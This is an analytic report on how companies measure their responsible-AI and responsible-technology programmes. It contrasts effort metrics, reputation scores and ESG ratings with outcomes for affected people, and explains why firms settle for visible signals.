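# Measuring whether responsible-technology programmes change outcomes: reputation, compliance and effects on people

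## From effort to effect: what there is to measure

A responsible-technology programme is a company's organised effort to make its products fairer, safer or more inclusive. Companies run them under many names, including responsible AI, trust and safety, and product inclusion. A typical programme has a small central team, a written policy, a review that products go through before launch, software for testing products on different groups of people, and courses for engineers and managers. All of this costs money and leaves records, so a company can easily report how much of it there is. It is much harder to find out whether anyone outside the company is better off as a result.

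The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, has published something close to an official template. The OECD (2026), in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, recommends six steps to companies that supply, build or use AI systems. A company should:

- write responsible conduct into its policies and management systems
- identify and assess the harm that its operations, products and services cause or could cause
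- stop, prevent or reduce that harm
- track what it has done and with what results
- communicate how it is dealing with the harm
- provide a remedy, or help to provide one, where appropriate.

The steps are voluntary, and companies should work on them in parallel and repeatedly. Measurement is part of the fourth step. In its glossary to the guidance, the OECD uses "tracking" to cover the effectiveness and outcomes of the work as well as its completion, so a company that only counts finished reviews has done only part of that step.

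A programme should help affected people, meaning those whose lives a product changes, whether or not they use or buy it. For many products, the users, customers and affected people are different groups. For example, an employer buys a hiring tool, a recruiter uses it, and an applicant who may never learn that it exists gains or loses an interview. The OECD counts a wide range of people as affected, including people whose private data was used to train a system, workers who label data, workers whose employer monitors them with AI, and people who depend on government services that use AI.

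### The results chain

Evaluators of aid projects and public policy separate effort from effect with a results chain of five links: inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and long-term impact. Much of the vocabulary comes from the OECD. Its *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), published jointly with the Islamic Development Bank, defines inputs as the money, people, materials and institutional resources that go into a programme, and activities as the work that turns them into specific outputs. It defines impacts as the ultimate or longer-term effects, good or bad, intended or not.

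Outcomes come between outputs and impacts. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2003), in *評価関連用語*, a bilingual edition of the OECD's first glossary, gives the older definition of outcomes as the "likely or achieved" short-term and medium-term effects of a programme's outputs. Because of the word "likely", that definition includes forecasts. Here, "outcome" has the narrower meaning of a change in what happens to affected people, such as who gets a booking, sees a job advert or faces harassment.

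A hypothetical company sells hiring tools that score job applicants and recommend some of them for interview. Its engineers find that the tools recommend applicants over 50 less often than younger applicants with similar records. The company sets up a programme, trains 400 staff and reviews 30 hiring tools. The effect to measure is whether applicants over 50 now get more interviews.

| Link | What it covers | The invented company | What one could count |
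|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money, staff, data, equipment | A team of 12 and £3 million a year | Spending, headcount |
| Activities | The work itself | Running workshops, testing tools on sample applications | Workshops held, hours of testing |
| Outputs | What the programme produces directly | 400 staff trained, 30 tools reviewed | Share of staff trained, reviews completed |
| Outcomes | Changes in what happens to affected people | More interviews for applicants over 50 | Interviews per 100 applicants, by age |
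| Long-term impact | Lasting changes in lives and institutions | More people over 50 in steady work | Employment and earnings over several years |

Each level of results leads to the next only if certain untested conditions hold. The OECD/IsDB call these conditions assumptions, and there are at least five here. The workshops have to teach engineers something they can use. The reviewers have to find the fault in each tool, and the product teams have to fix it even when the fix delays a launch. Employers have to install the new version, and recruiters have to invite the people it recommends. If any of these fails, the company can still truthfully report that it trained 400 people and reviewed 30 tools, while older applicants get no more interviews than before.

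Companies usually judge their programmes by two other kinds of measure, and both can be related to the chain. A compliance metric measures whether a company took a required step or met a required threshold. Most compliance metrics measure activities and outputs, such as whether a review took place or a manager signed a form, and most social indicators in common use also measure effort. Some compliance metrics measure more than effort. If a rule required a hiring tool to recommend older applicants at close to the rate for younger ones, a pass would be evidence of how the tool treats people, though not of who gets an interview.

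A reputational metric measures how others see the company, through press tone, trust surveys, rankings and ratings. It doesn't correspond to any one link in the chain, because journalists, raters and survey respondents form their view from whatever reaches them. That may be a scandal, an announcement about training or, less often, evidence of outcomes. Their opinion is an effect on the company. A favourable newspaper article about the 400 trained staff could appear before any hiring tool had changed.

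### Risk to the company and harm to people

The word "risk" is similarly ambiguous, so a company can fill in a risk register carefully and list only dangers to itself. The OECD uses the word to mean the likelihood of harm to people, the environment and society that a company causes, contributes to or is directly linked to, an approach it calls "outward-facing". The international risk-management standard ISO 31000 is instead about directing and controlling an organisation with regard to risk. The risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology follows ISO 31000 and counts opportunities as well as threats.

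Investors' ratings have the same problem, according to Michael Goldhaber of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In Governance Intelligence's *NYU report calls for ESG rethink* (2023), he says that ESG frameworks, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, measure how social and environmental risks may harm shareholders, "rather than how business may harm the world". A company that does a lot of harm can therefore still score well if it is protected against the consequences.

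Two more invented events show how much the risk to a company can differ from the harm to people. In the first, the hiring company's chatbot makes a crude joke about a well-known politician during a public demonstration. The video spreads, two customers suspend their contracts and the share price falls. The risk to the company is high, but job applicants suffer almost no harm. In the second, an update to one hiring tool marks down everyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history. The fault lasts eight months and denies interviews to 3,000 people, many of them carers or people who had been ill. The harm is large, but the applicants never see their scores, so none complains, no newspaper reports the fault and the company loses nothing.

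A company's loss from a harmful event depends on whether somebody notices the event, traces it to the company and has the power to penalise it, but the harm happens either way. Loss and harm rise together when courts, regulators, reporters or customers find out. The OECD relies on this link when it argues that a reputation for responsible practice brings easier access to capital and that prevention avoids costly reputational damage. The argument is strongest for visible harm. A company that ranks its problems by the risk to itself will put the faulty update near the bottom.

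### Process audits and outcome audits

Companies often answer doubts about their products by pointing to an audit, but the word covers very different checks. In *Algorithmic audit*, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, describes checks ranging from reading governance documents to testing an algorithm's outputs to inspecting its inner workings.

A process audit checks whether people followed the right procedures. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) reports that the engineering body IEEE defines an audit as an independent evaluation of whether software products and processes conform to the applicable regulations, standards, plans and procedures. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), auditors establish that adequate policies exist, verify that the organisation complies with them, test the controls,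 look for violations and recommend changes. At the invented company, they would ask for the training register and the 30 review reports. They might well discover that four of the reviews never took place, but they would not learn whether the other 26 did any good.

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes a case from work by legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle. US regulators often require companies that have violated people's privacy to obtain an outside assessment of their privacy programme. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance. During the same period, courts ruled against the company several times, including in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law. These assessments compare a company with its own goals rather than an outside standard, so the German Marshall Fund considers them less rigorous than audits, and the case is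 not a fair test of every process audit. It does show that a company can receive a clean report on its procedures while facing serious legal trouble over its services.

An outcome audit checks how a system in use affects different people, regardless of the procedures its makers followed. Writers use the term in two senses.

In the first sense, an outcome audit covers rates in a system's outputs (the scores, rankings or recommendations it produces), as distinct from the programme's outputs, such as staff trained. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) quotes a definition of this kind from the researchers Raji and Buolamwini, who describe an algorithmic audit as involving the collection and analysis of outcomes from a fixed algorithm or a defined model within a system. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, in which auditors compare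 success rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, classes this audit as an outcome audit.

In the second sense, an outcome audit covers later effects on people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* gives the two senses different names. A "bias audit" is a narrow test of a system's inputs and results, while an "algorithmic impact evaluation" is a study of what a system has done to its users, or to the population it affects, once it is in use. The paper's example of the latter is a Stanford evaluation of a risk-prediction tool at Allegheny County's child welfare office.

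The invented company can have both audits done and get two different answers. Before the programme, its tools recommended 12 of every 100 applicants over 50, and a year later they recommend 18. An outcome audit of the system's outputs finds a gain of six percentage points. But recruiters pass over some of the people the tools recommend, so the share of older applicants who get an interview has risen only from 10 in 100 to 13. An outcome audit of later effects finds a gain of three percentage points. Both figures are correct, so the rest of this report always states which kind of outcome audit it means.

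The gap between the two senses is partly a gap in knowledge. In *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, Jenkins and Nericcio (2023) report one expert's view that it is not possible to say which kind of AI output is liable to cause which kind of damage. They imagine a hospital choosing between two systems that detect diabetic eye disease. One raises more false alarms, which lead to needless treatment, while the other misses more cases, and those patients get later and less promising care. The error rates alone do not show which system is better for patients. They propose a "Human Impact Scorecard" that would connect such figures to aspects of a good life, such as bodily health.

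Each type of audit also misses some problems. *The argument for holistic AI audits* describes an employer whose algorithm gives unequal recommendations and who then adjusts the results until they look balanced. An audit of the system's outputs would raise no concern, although US civil rights law forbids changing scores on the basis of protected characteristics. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits of how large platforms manage risk, but auditors who check only controls and procedures can approve well-meant safeguards that do not work. The essay recommends combining both types of audit. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites studies of Local Law 144 that discuss how an outcome audit can meet the law's requirements and still assess bias incompletely.

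### Counterfactual, attribution and Goodhart's law

Even if the company accepts the figure of three more interviews per 100 older applicants, it still does not know how many of them the programme caused. That depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the programme. Nobody can observe it, so evaluators estimate it, often from a control group of similar people whom the programme did not reach. If interviews rose from 10 to 13 per 100 applicants, but a shortage of workers would have raised them to 12 anyway, the programme added one interview per 100 applicants.

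Attribution means showing that the programme caused at least part of the change. The OECD/IsDB treat it as a question of how much of an observed effect is due to the programme, after allowing for other influences and outside shocks. Most of the work is ruling out what the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* calls an alternative explanation, a plausible account of the change that does not involve the programme. For the hiring company, the labour shortage is one such explanation, and a court ruling on age discrimination that frightened employers would be another.

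Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop working well once it is used as a target. The OECD/IsDB note that an indicator is always approximate, and a target gives people a reason to exploit the difference between the indicator and what it stands for. If managers' bonuses depend on the number of tools reviewed, reviewers will start with the simplest tools and write shorter reports, so the count will rise while they find fewer faults. Measures closer to affected people can be exploited too. A product team with a target for the share of older applicants recommended could reach it by recommending them for vacancies that employers have already filled.

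## What companies count now

Companies judge their responsible-technology programmes mostly by press coverage, opinion surveys, investors' ratings, public scorecards and their own records. Whoever compiles each measure chooses what to include and how to combine it, and those choices limit what readers can learn about the people affected.

### Press coverage and reputation surveys

Large companies often pay a media-monitoring service to follow their press coverage. The service collects articles that mention the company, and software or human readers label each one positive, neutral or negative. A common summary is net tone, which is the number of positive articles minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total number of articles.

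Suppose the hiring company from the previous section appears in 200 articles in one quarter, of which 90 are positive, 80 neutral and 30 negative. Its net tone is (90 − 30) ÷ 200, or 30%. In the next quarter it announces that it has trained 400 staff, and 60 more positive articles repeat the press release. Net tone rises to (150 − 30) ÷ 260, or 46%, although every hiring tool works as before. The faulty update that denied 3,000 people an interview doesn't lower the figure, because no journalist knows about it.

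Reputation scores usually come from surveys. A polling firm asks the public, customers or investors how far they trust a company or whether it behaves responsibly, and converts the average answer to a scale such as 0 to 100. That average can easily hide the views of the people affected. If only 20 of 1,000 respondents have ever applied for a job through the company's tools, and each of them marks the company down by 50 points, its score falls by one point.

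Some data firms look for ESG problems themselves instead of relying on what companies report. O'Connor and Labowitz (2017), in *Putting the "S" in ESG*, describe one such firm, RepRisk, which uses software and human researchers to search the media and other public sources. This method can find only problems that someone has made public, so it works better for a factory fire than for a biased ranking that no applicant can see.

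### ESG ratings

An ESG rating normally starts with what a company discloses. In 2017, when O'Connor and Labowitz studied the industry for New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the two main reporting standards came from the Global Reporting Initiative and the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB). The Global Reporting Initiative required companies to follow three general standards, but let them choose among the more specific ones by deciding which topics were "material", or important enough to report. Often nobody outside the company checked whether its report was accurate or complete.

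Data firms then collected the disclosures or sent out their own questionnaires. Bloomberg gathered ESG data from more than 11,000 companies, and the firm behind the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices sent a yearly assessment to more than 3,000. A rater scores such answers, weights the scores by topic and adds them up. O'Connor and Labowitz found that most raters kept their exact methods private.

A team of researchers classified 1,753 social indicators by what they measured. The indicators came from 12 frameworks: three reporting standards for companies, three products for investors and six rankings by human-rights specialists. The researchers classed an indicator as "effort" if it covered resources or activities, such as donations, policies, training and audits. They classed it as "effects" if it covered outcomes or longer-term impacts, such as the number of rights violations reported, jobs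 created or diversity among senior leaders.

Of the 1,753 indicators, 92% measured companies' efforts and 8% measured the effects. More than half (58%) concerned how a company governed social issues internally or gathered and assessed information. Fewer than 20% concerned how it dealt with outside groups or remedied harm. If a rater weighted all the indicators equally, a company could score 92 out of 100 while failing every indicator of its effects.

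The frameworks written by human-rights specialists were the most one-sided, with 98% of their indicators measuring effort. Three of the six measured only effort: Oxfam's Behind the Brands, KnowTheChain and the Enough Project's rankings on conflict minerals. O'Connor and Labowitz suggest that this is because small research teams built the rankings largely from what companies published. Companies prefer to publicise their efforts, since finding out whether those efforts worked costs more and may embarrass them.

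Two exceptions support that explanation. Effects made up 51% of Bloomberg's indicators, possibly because companies have reason to give investors sensitive information they would not give campaigners. The share was 34% for SASB, which writes its standards for companies' own use and so could assume full access to internal data.

Even the 8% overstates how many indicators measure outcomes for affected people. Diversity among senior leaders describes a company's own management, and the number of reported violations can rise because a complaints line has started to work. The percentages also describe frameworks from 2017 and count indicators without accounting for their weight in the final score, so they are good evidence of what raters asked about then but weaker evidence of what determines a rating today.

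The European Union has since made some of this reporting compulsory. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires companies to report their effects on people as well as the financial risks to themselves. One of its reporting standards, S4, covers consumers and end-users. A company that considers this topic material must describe its policies, actions and targets, and how it consults users and handles their complaints. The standard contains no common measure of what happens to users, such as a rate of harm that readers could compare across companies.

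The duty also covers fewer companies than the EU first planned. Under cuts agreed in December 2025, it applies only to those with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. Many makers of hiring software are too small to be covered, and even for those that are, a rejected applicant may not count as an end-user.

### The companies' own figures

A company has access to its own records, so its reports could show more than an outside rater can see. Two recent examples, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) and Google's *Progress Report* (2026), describe policies and testing at length and include some prominent figures. The table sorts those figures along the results chain, with a separate row for compliance metrics.

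| Type of figure | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | More than 100 operations by its AI Red Team in 2025 | More than 350 exercises by its content red team in 2025 |
| Outputs | Nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, in the year to June 2026; 99% of employees completed a conduct course | Nearly 1 million eye screenings supported by AI; flood forecasts covering more than 2 billion people |
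| Compliance | ISO 42001 certification for nine AI products | European safety marking for the eye-screening system |
| Outcomes, or signs of them | More than 600 reports escalated to full AI safety or security cases in 2025, 13% of them classed as "AI-derived harm" | A 90% drop in food insecurity among households in a Nigerian cash-transfer scheme |

The only figures on the key takeaways page of Microsoft's report are 2,500 product reviews and 450 reviews of sensitive uses, such as those that could affect someone's access to healthcare, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. These figures show that Microsoft does many reviews. To judge whether the reviews protect anyone, a reader would also need to know how many products the reviewers changed, delayed or stopped, and whether this reduced harm.

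The course that 99% of employees completed is Trust Code, Microsoft's general training in business conduct, in which responsible AI is one of the most prominent topics. The completion rate is evidence that nearly all employees have been introduced to responsible AI, which is a much weaker result than 99% of engineers knowing how to test a product for bias.

Red teams attack a company's own systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do. Microsoft's team carried out one and a half times as much testing as in the previous year. The team may have tested the same products more thoroughly or tested more products just as thoroughly. The number of testing operations also doesn't show how many faults the team found or how many remain.

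The ISO 42001 standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, so a certificate resembles the result of a process audit.

Microsoft's incident figures come closer to measuring effects on people. Its Security Response Center received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025 and escalated more than 600 of them to full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 28% of the cases as "not a vulnerability" and 13%, or about 80, as "AI-derived harm". One case might involve a single person or many thousands. The counts also depend on people noticing a problem and knowing where to report it. If the number of cases doubled next year, the cause could be more harm, better reporting or more researchers looking for faults.

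Google's report includes different numbers because it covers products meant to do good as well as work on preventing harm. The eye-screening system looks for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Screenings are an output, while the outcome would be people who keep their sight because a screening found the disease in time and they received treatment. A clinic with no specialist to refer patients to could add thousands of screenings without saving anyone's sight.

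The flood figure measures reach, meaning the number of people Google's forecasts cover. Google gives this number as 700 million in the foreword to the report and more than 2 billion in a later case study. Both are far larger than the number of people who received a warning and could act on it.

The 90% drop in food insecurity that Google reports measures an outcome. It comes from a project in Nigeria with the charity GiveDirectly, in which flood forecasts triggered cash payments to more than 3,250 households before the water arrived. Google credits the collaboration with the whole drop and describes no comparison group. The figure may be accurate, but it does not show how much of the drop came from the project, or from the forecasts in particular. Money reduces hunger with or without a forecast, and food supplies also change with the season. Isolating the forecasts' effect would require comparing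 these households with similar ones that received the same amount of cash after a flood.

The software company SAP uses similar counts. Medert (2026), who works at SAP, writes in *Your AI Advantage Will Come From Governance, Not Performance* that the company assessed 860 AI use cases in 2025 and sent the 44% it classed as high-risk for further assessment. He adds that some projects could not go ahead in their original form, but does not say how many. That count would be a better measure of the review's influence than the number of use cases assessed.

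Surveys across industries often count an even earlier step, whether a company has a policy at all. Medert cites an assessment by the ratings firm S&P Global in which 36% of responding companies had an AI policy, either separate or within their wider governance rules. He also cites research by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, which found that 12.4% of 2,972 companies had an explicit policy on human oversight of AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), more organisations are adopting responsible-AI policies, but this work is not keeping pace with AI deployment.

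### How much detail AI developers publish

Some company reports include tests of how a system behaves. Microsoft, for instance, describes a manual review of more than 2,000 pictures from its image generator MAI-Image-2, in which staff judged "only a very small number" potentially harmful. That phrase is too vague to compare with another company's result or with next year's.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured how common such gaps are in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing foundation models, the general-purpose models that many AI products run on, and 248 later sources, such as research papers and public leaderboards. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources, developers produced 17, and in the other 20 a developer tested its own models alongside competitors' models.

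The researchers looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each report on each subject from 0 to 3:

- 0 if it contained no evaluation
- 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias
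- 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context.

Developers' evaluations of their own models averaged 0.77, and evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64. Part of this gap probably arose because the researchers searched for outside sources by subject. An academic paper on bias entered the data because it tested for bias, whereas a developer's release report counted even if it never mentioned bias. But the gap is large and appeared in all seven subjects. Outsiders cannot supply all the missing information, because only the developer knows how much electricity a training run used or what it paid the people who labelled the data. Only 8% of developers' reports covered those workers.

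Reporting on environmental costs and bias has become less detailed over time. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. The average for bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. Some quarters contain only a few models, and the mix of companies changes, so the exact changes from quarter to quarter mean little. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines when they compared successive releases by the same developer. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release.

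To learn why, the researchers interviewed ten people who worked on models or their governance at commercial and non-profit developers. One said that bias gets reasonable attention but is "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that the environment has become a sensitive subject, so companies report nothing rather than look bad. Interviewees also complained of too few staff and too few meaningful tests, and one argued that bias depends so much on context that no test for it exists.

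Developers and outsiders covered sensitive content more consistently than any other subject. An interviewee explained that businesses concentrate on toxic output because they worry about their reputations, and that bias and unequal performance carry less reputational risk. Similarly, the chatbot's crude joke in the previous section carries more reputational risk than the faulty update.

These interviews are few and come mostly from Europe and North America, so they explain some developers' choices but cannot show how common each reason is. More fundamentally, the scores rate only how much detail a report contains, not whether the test was sound or whether anyone was better off. A developer that published a thorough test showing severe bias would receive a 3, while one that removed the bias but mentioned its checks in a single sentence would receive a 1. The study also leaves out effects that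 appear only once people use a model in a particular setting, such as a hospital or a recruitment office.

### What scorecards reward

Public scorecards compare companies, which makes them attractive to journalists and to the companies that score highest. In 2023 and 2024 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 16 AI companies, covering areas such as testing, security and research into risks to society. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

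The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed about a year after most of the others. The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and excluded news reports, leaks and outside analysis. A company received a point when its documents gave enough evidence that it had done what it promised. A zero could mean that it had done nothing or that it had kept its work private. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, though some may have had a good security reason to say little.

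Several points were easy to earn. Every company scored for reporting what its model can do, which also helps sell it. The average score for labelling AI-made sound and images was 92%, partly because eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce either and so passed automatically. On child protection, Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although they note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against it, because the commitment was too vague to support a stricter test. Meta's point is therefore not evidence that children on its platforms are safer.

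Another scorecard, the AI Safety Index from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, graded eight companies in its December 2025 edition and gave none higher than a C+. Much of the grade depends on policies, governance and disclosure, but the section on current harms also uses standard tests of the companies' models, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A company can improve that part of its grade by changing how its model behaves, which brings the index closer to an outcome audit of a system's outputs. The tests still use prepared questions, so a better result does not show that fewer people came to harm.

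The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University started in 2023, rates how open developers are. Its 100 indicators cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. A developer can earn a point by disclosing an unflattering fact, so a high score suggests that outsiders can examine the company, but not that they would approve of what they found. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The use and effects of models after release were among the subjects developers disclosed least about.

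## Why companies settle for these signals

Companies could learn far more about affected people from their own records than they publish. Part of the gap exists because outcomes are slow and difficult to measure. The rest has to do with what managers get credit for, what outsiders expect to see and what lawyers fear.

### Fear of bad press

Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). All worked on projects to make AI fairer or more accountable, 11 of them outside their official duties. They most often described organisations that acted only under outside pressure, especially after catastrophic media attention. Some interviewees had learned to use this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news outlet, found out about a problem.

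Most of the interviewees also said they lacked metrics that captured the true impact of their work. Product teams counted clicks, new users and lost customers, and companies usually judged the interviewees themselves on whether their work brought in revenue. They described seven obstacles:

- Product teams work to short deadlines, so they do not consider measures of long-term outcomes.
- Time pressure pushes individuals towards short-term goals that are easier to measure.
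- Engineering teams often lack the skills for qualitative research, so it gets low priority.
- Leaders may expect "magic", such as an easy fix that does not exist.
- Organisations do not measure the qualities of good leadership.
- They do not reward leaders who deal with problems early.
- Performance reviews ignore responsible-AI work, so staff get little or no credit for it.

Better statistics would remove few of these obstacles. The hiring company could accurately measure how often older applicants get interviews and still promote managers for launching on time.

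The same fear of the press appears in later interviews. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies between July and September 2023 for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*. All of them named bad publicity as a major motive, while good press had much less influence. Six said it helped to have a list of other companies' public failures ready, and one of them called this the most effective argument.

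Companies that fear headlines focus on faults a journalist could find rather than hidden ones like the hiring company's faulty update. This fear can also hold back useful work. One interviewee's company was working on responsible AI but was too afraid of criticism to talk about it or introduce anything that would make it visible.

Outside pressure also has to compete with a product team's own targets. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Product teams were generally friendly to the ethics workers but put launch dates and their company's "North Star" metrics first. These metrics are the few figures, such as revenue or monthly users, that everyone at the company works to raise.

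One interviewee had been an intern at a large company that depended on user engagement. His job was to find evidence that harmful events linked to the platform would cost the company more than slowing the platform down. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there. He also had three managers in three months, because the company kept reorganising its teams. At that rate, a year-long study of outcomes could outlast the team that commissioned it.

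All of these interviews took place before the end of 2023, with people who agreed to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The interviews are good evidence of how the pressures work, but they cannot show how many companies face them.

Some of this account is also out of date. Microsoft's nearly 2,500 product reviews in a year go far beyond the volunteer efforts of 2019. The motive seems to have changed less. People at AI developers told Reuel and colleagues, for their 2025 study, that worries about reputation still influence which tests get attention.

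### Effort follows rewards

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why a bonus can make important work worse. In their "multitask" model, an employee has several tasks, and the employer can measure some much better than others. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, a strong reward for the easily measured ones draws effort away from the rest, even when the rest matter more.

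Suppose the manager of the hiring company's programme has 10 units of effort to divide. Some go to visible work, *v*, such as completing reviews and training staff. The others go to effects, *e*, such as finding out why older applicants miss interviews and fixing the cause. The company rewards the manager according to this formula:

reward = 3√*v* + √*e*

The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort on a task earns less than the one before. The 3 means that visible work earns three times as much as work on effects for the same effort.

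If the manager divides the effort equally, the reward is 3√5 + √5, or about 8.9. Moving one unit from effects to visible work adds about 0.64 to the reward for visible work and takes about 0.24 from the reward for effects, so the manager gains by moving it. The gains stop when a little more effort would earn the same on either task:

3 ÷ (2√*v*) = 1 ÷ (2√*e*), so √*v* = 3√*e* and *v* = 9*e*

The effort spent on visible work and on effects must add up to 10 units, so nine go to visible work and one to effects, for a reward of 10. A threefold difference in reward produces a ninefold difference in effort. If visible work earned only twice as much as work on effects, the split would be eight to two, and with equal rewards it would be five to five.

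Neither the manager in this example nor the company has to be cynical. The number of interviews that older applicants get also depends on recruiters, court rulings and the state of the labour market. A manager whose pay depended on that number would carry a risk that effort couldn't remove, so the company has a good reason to give the number little weight when setting pay. It could measure effects more accurately and reward them more, or it could reward visible work less. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can work better than any bonus when an important task is too hard to measure.

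The model assumes that the tasks compete. If a careful review counts towards the manager's target and also finds the fault that keeps older applicants from getting job interviews, rewarding reviews helps those applicants. Wang, Datta and Dickerson's research interviews suggest that there is some competition, as ten of their 16 interviewees said that responsible AI came second to a product's usefulness and financial success.

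Measuring outcomes also takes effort. Ali and colleagues describe ethics staff who had to spend time trying to measure goals that might not be measurable, when they could have been introducing practices likely to help. If an outcome measure never leads to a change in the product, it only adds to the company's visible activity.

### Policies that earn legitimacy

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt policies, departments and job titles partly because outsiders see them as signs of a properly run organisation. These structures bring legitimacy, which helps an organisation attract money, staff and customers whether or not the structures improve its work. The organisation connects them only loosely to that work so that they don't disrupt it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

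Ali and colleagues give the example of a school. A principal can introduce a policy to improve teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Even if they do follow it, the school may play down the measures of achievement that would show whether the policy worked.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) distinguished the two gaps in this example. Policy–practice decoupling occurs when staff do not do what the policy requires, for example if four of the hiring company's 30 reviews never took place. Means–ends decoupling occurs when staff do what is required, but it has little to do with the result the policy is meant to achieve, for example if the other 26 reviews took place and older applicants still got no more interviews. A process audit can detect only policy–practice decoupling.

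Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling has become more common as society demands more transparency. Outsiders now see a policy that nobody follows as a moral failure, so organisations have good reason to carry out their policies whether or not they work. The problem is more likely where outcomes are hard to measure, where staff champion an outside cause, and where an organisation faces conflicting demands. Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics a likely case for these reasons. If they are right, stricter process audits could make companies follow their policies more closely without much benefit to the people affected.

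One of their interviews shows how separate a programme can be from the products it is meant to improve. A director at a large technology company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said that launches were reviewed and that ethical issues "rarely surface" because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the same company for racial bias in its algorithms.

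The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers respond to vague laws. US civil rights law banned discrimination at work but did not specify how employers should comply. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaints procedures. Edelman called these symbolic structures because they demonstrate attention to the law whether or not they reduce discrimination.

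Edelman and colleagues' *When Organizations Rule* (2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated the presence of such structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. A company that expects courts to treat AI programmes the same way has a legal reason to build a visible one and less reason to find out whether it works.

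A symbolic programme can still do some good. Ali and colleagues reject the simple charge of "ethics washing" because ethics staff did persuade colleagues to change some products, although their success depended heavily on who those colleagues were. Two of the people Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed thought that performing responsibility in public could lead to real action. It is also hard to infer intent from decoupling, because a company that cannot measure its results looks much the same from outside as one that would rather not know them.

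### When research becomes evidence

A company that measures harm may be collecting evidence against itself. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, so an internal study can end up in front of a jury. One person told Wang, Datta and Dickerson that even a lawsuit with little merit could reach discovery and uncover something embarrassing. Laws that restrict the collection or use of data on characteristics such as race and sex can also prevent a company from checking whether it treats groups differently.

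Meta, which owns Facebook, is the best-documented case. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes a court filing by US school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. According to the filing, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. The school districts allege that Meta called off further work and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings.

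Meta gives a different account. Its spokesman Andy Stone, quoted by Legal Reader, said Project Mercury began with a pilot to see whether the researchers could overcome "expectation effects". People in such a study know they have left Facebook, so if they have read that the platform is bad for them, they may expect to feel better and report that they do. Stone said the pilot did not overcome these effects, so the study ended.

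This objection is serious because nobody can give participants a placebo version of leaving Facebook. But it makes the result uncertain rather than wrong, and uncertainty on such an important question is also a reason to design a better study. Project Mercury is weak evidence that legal risk in particular stops research, because it took place two years before courts combined the lawsuits over young people's use of social media, and Meta says it stopped the project because of its method.

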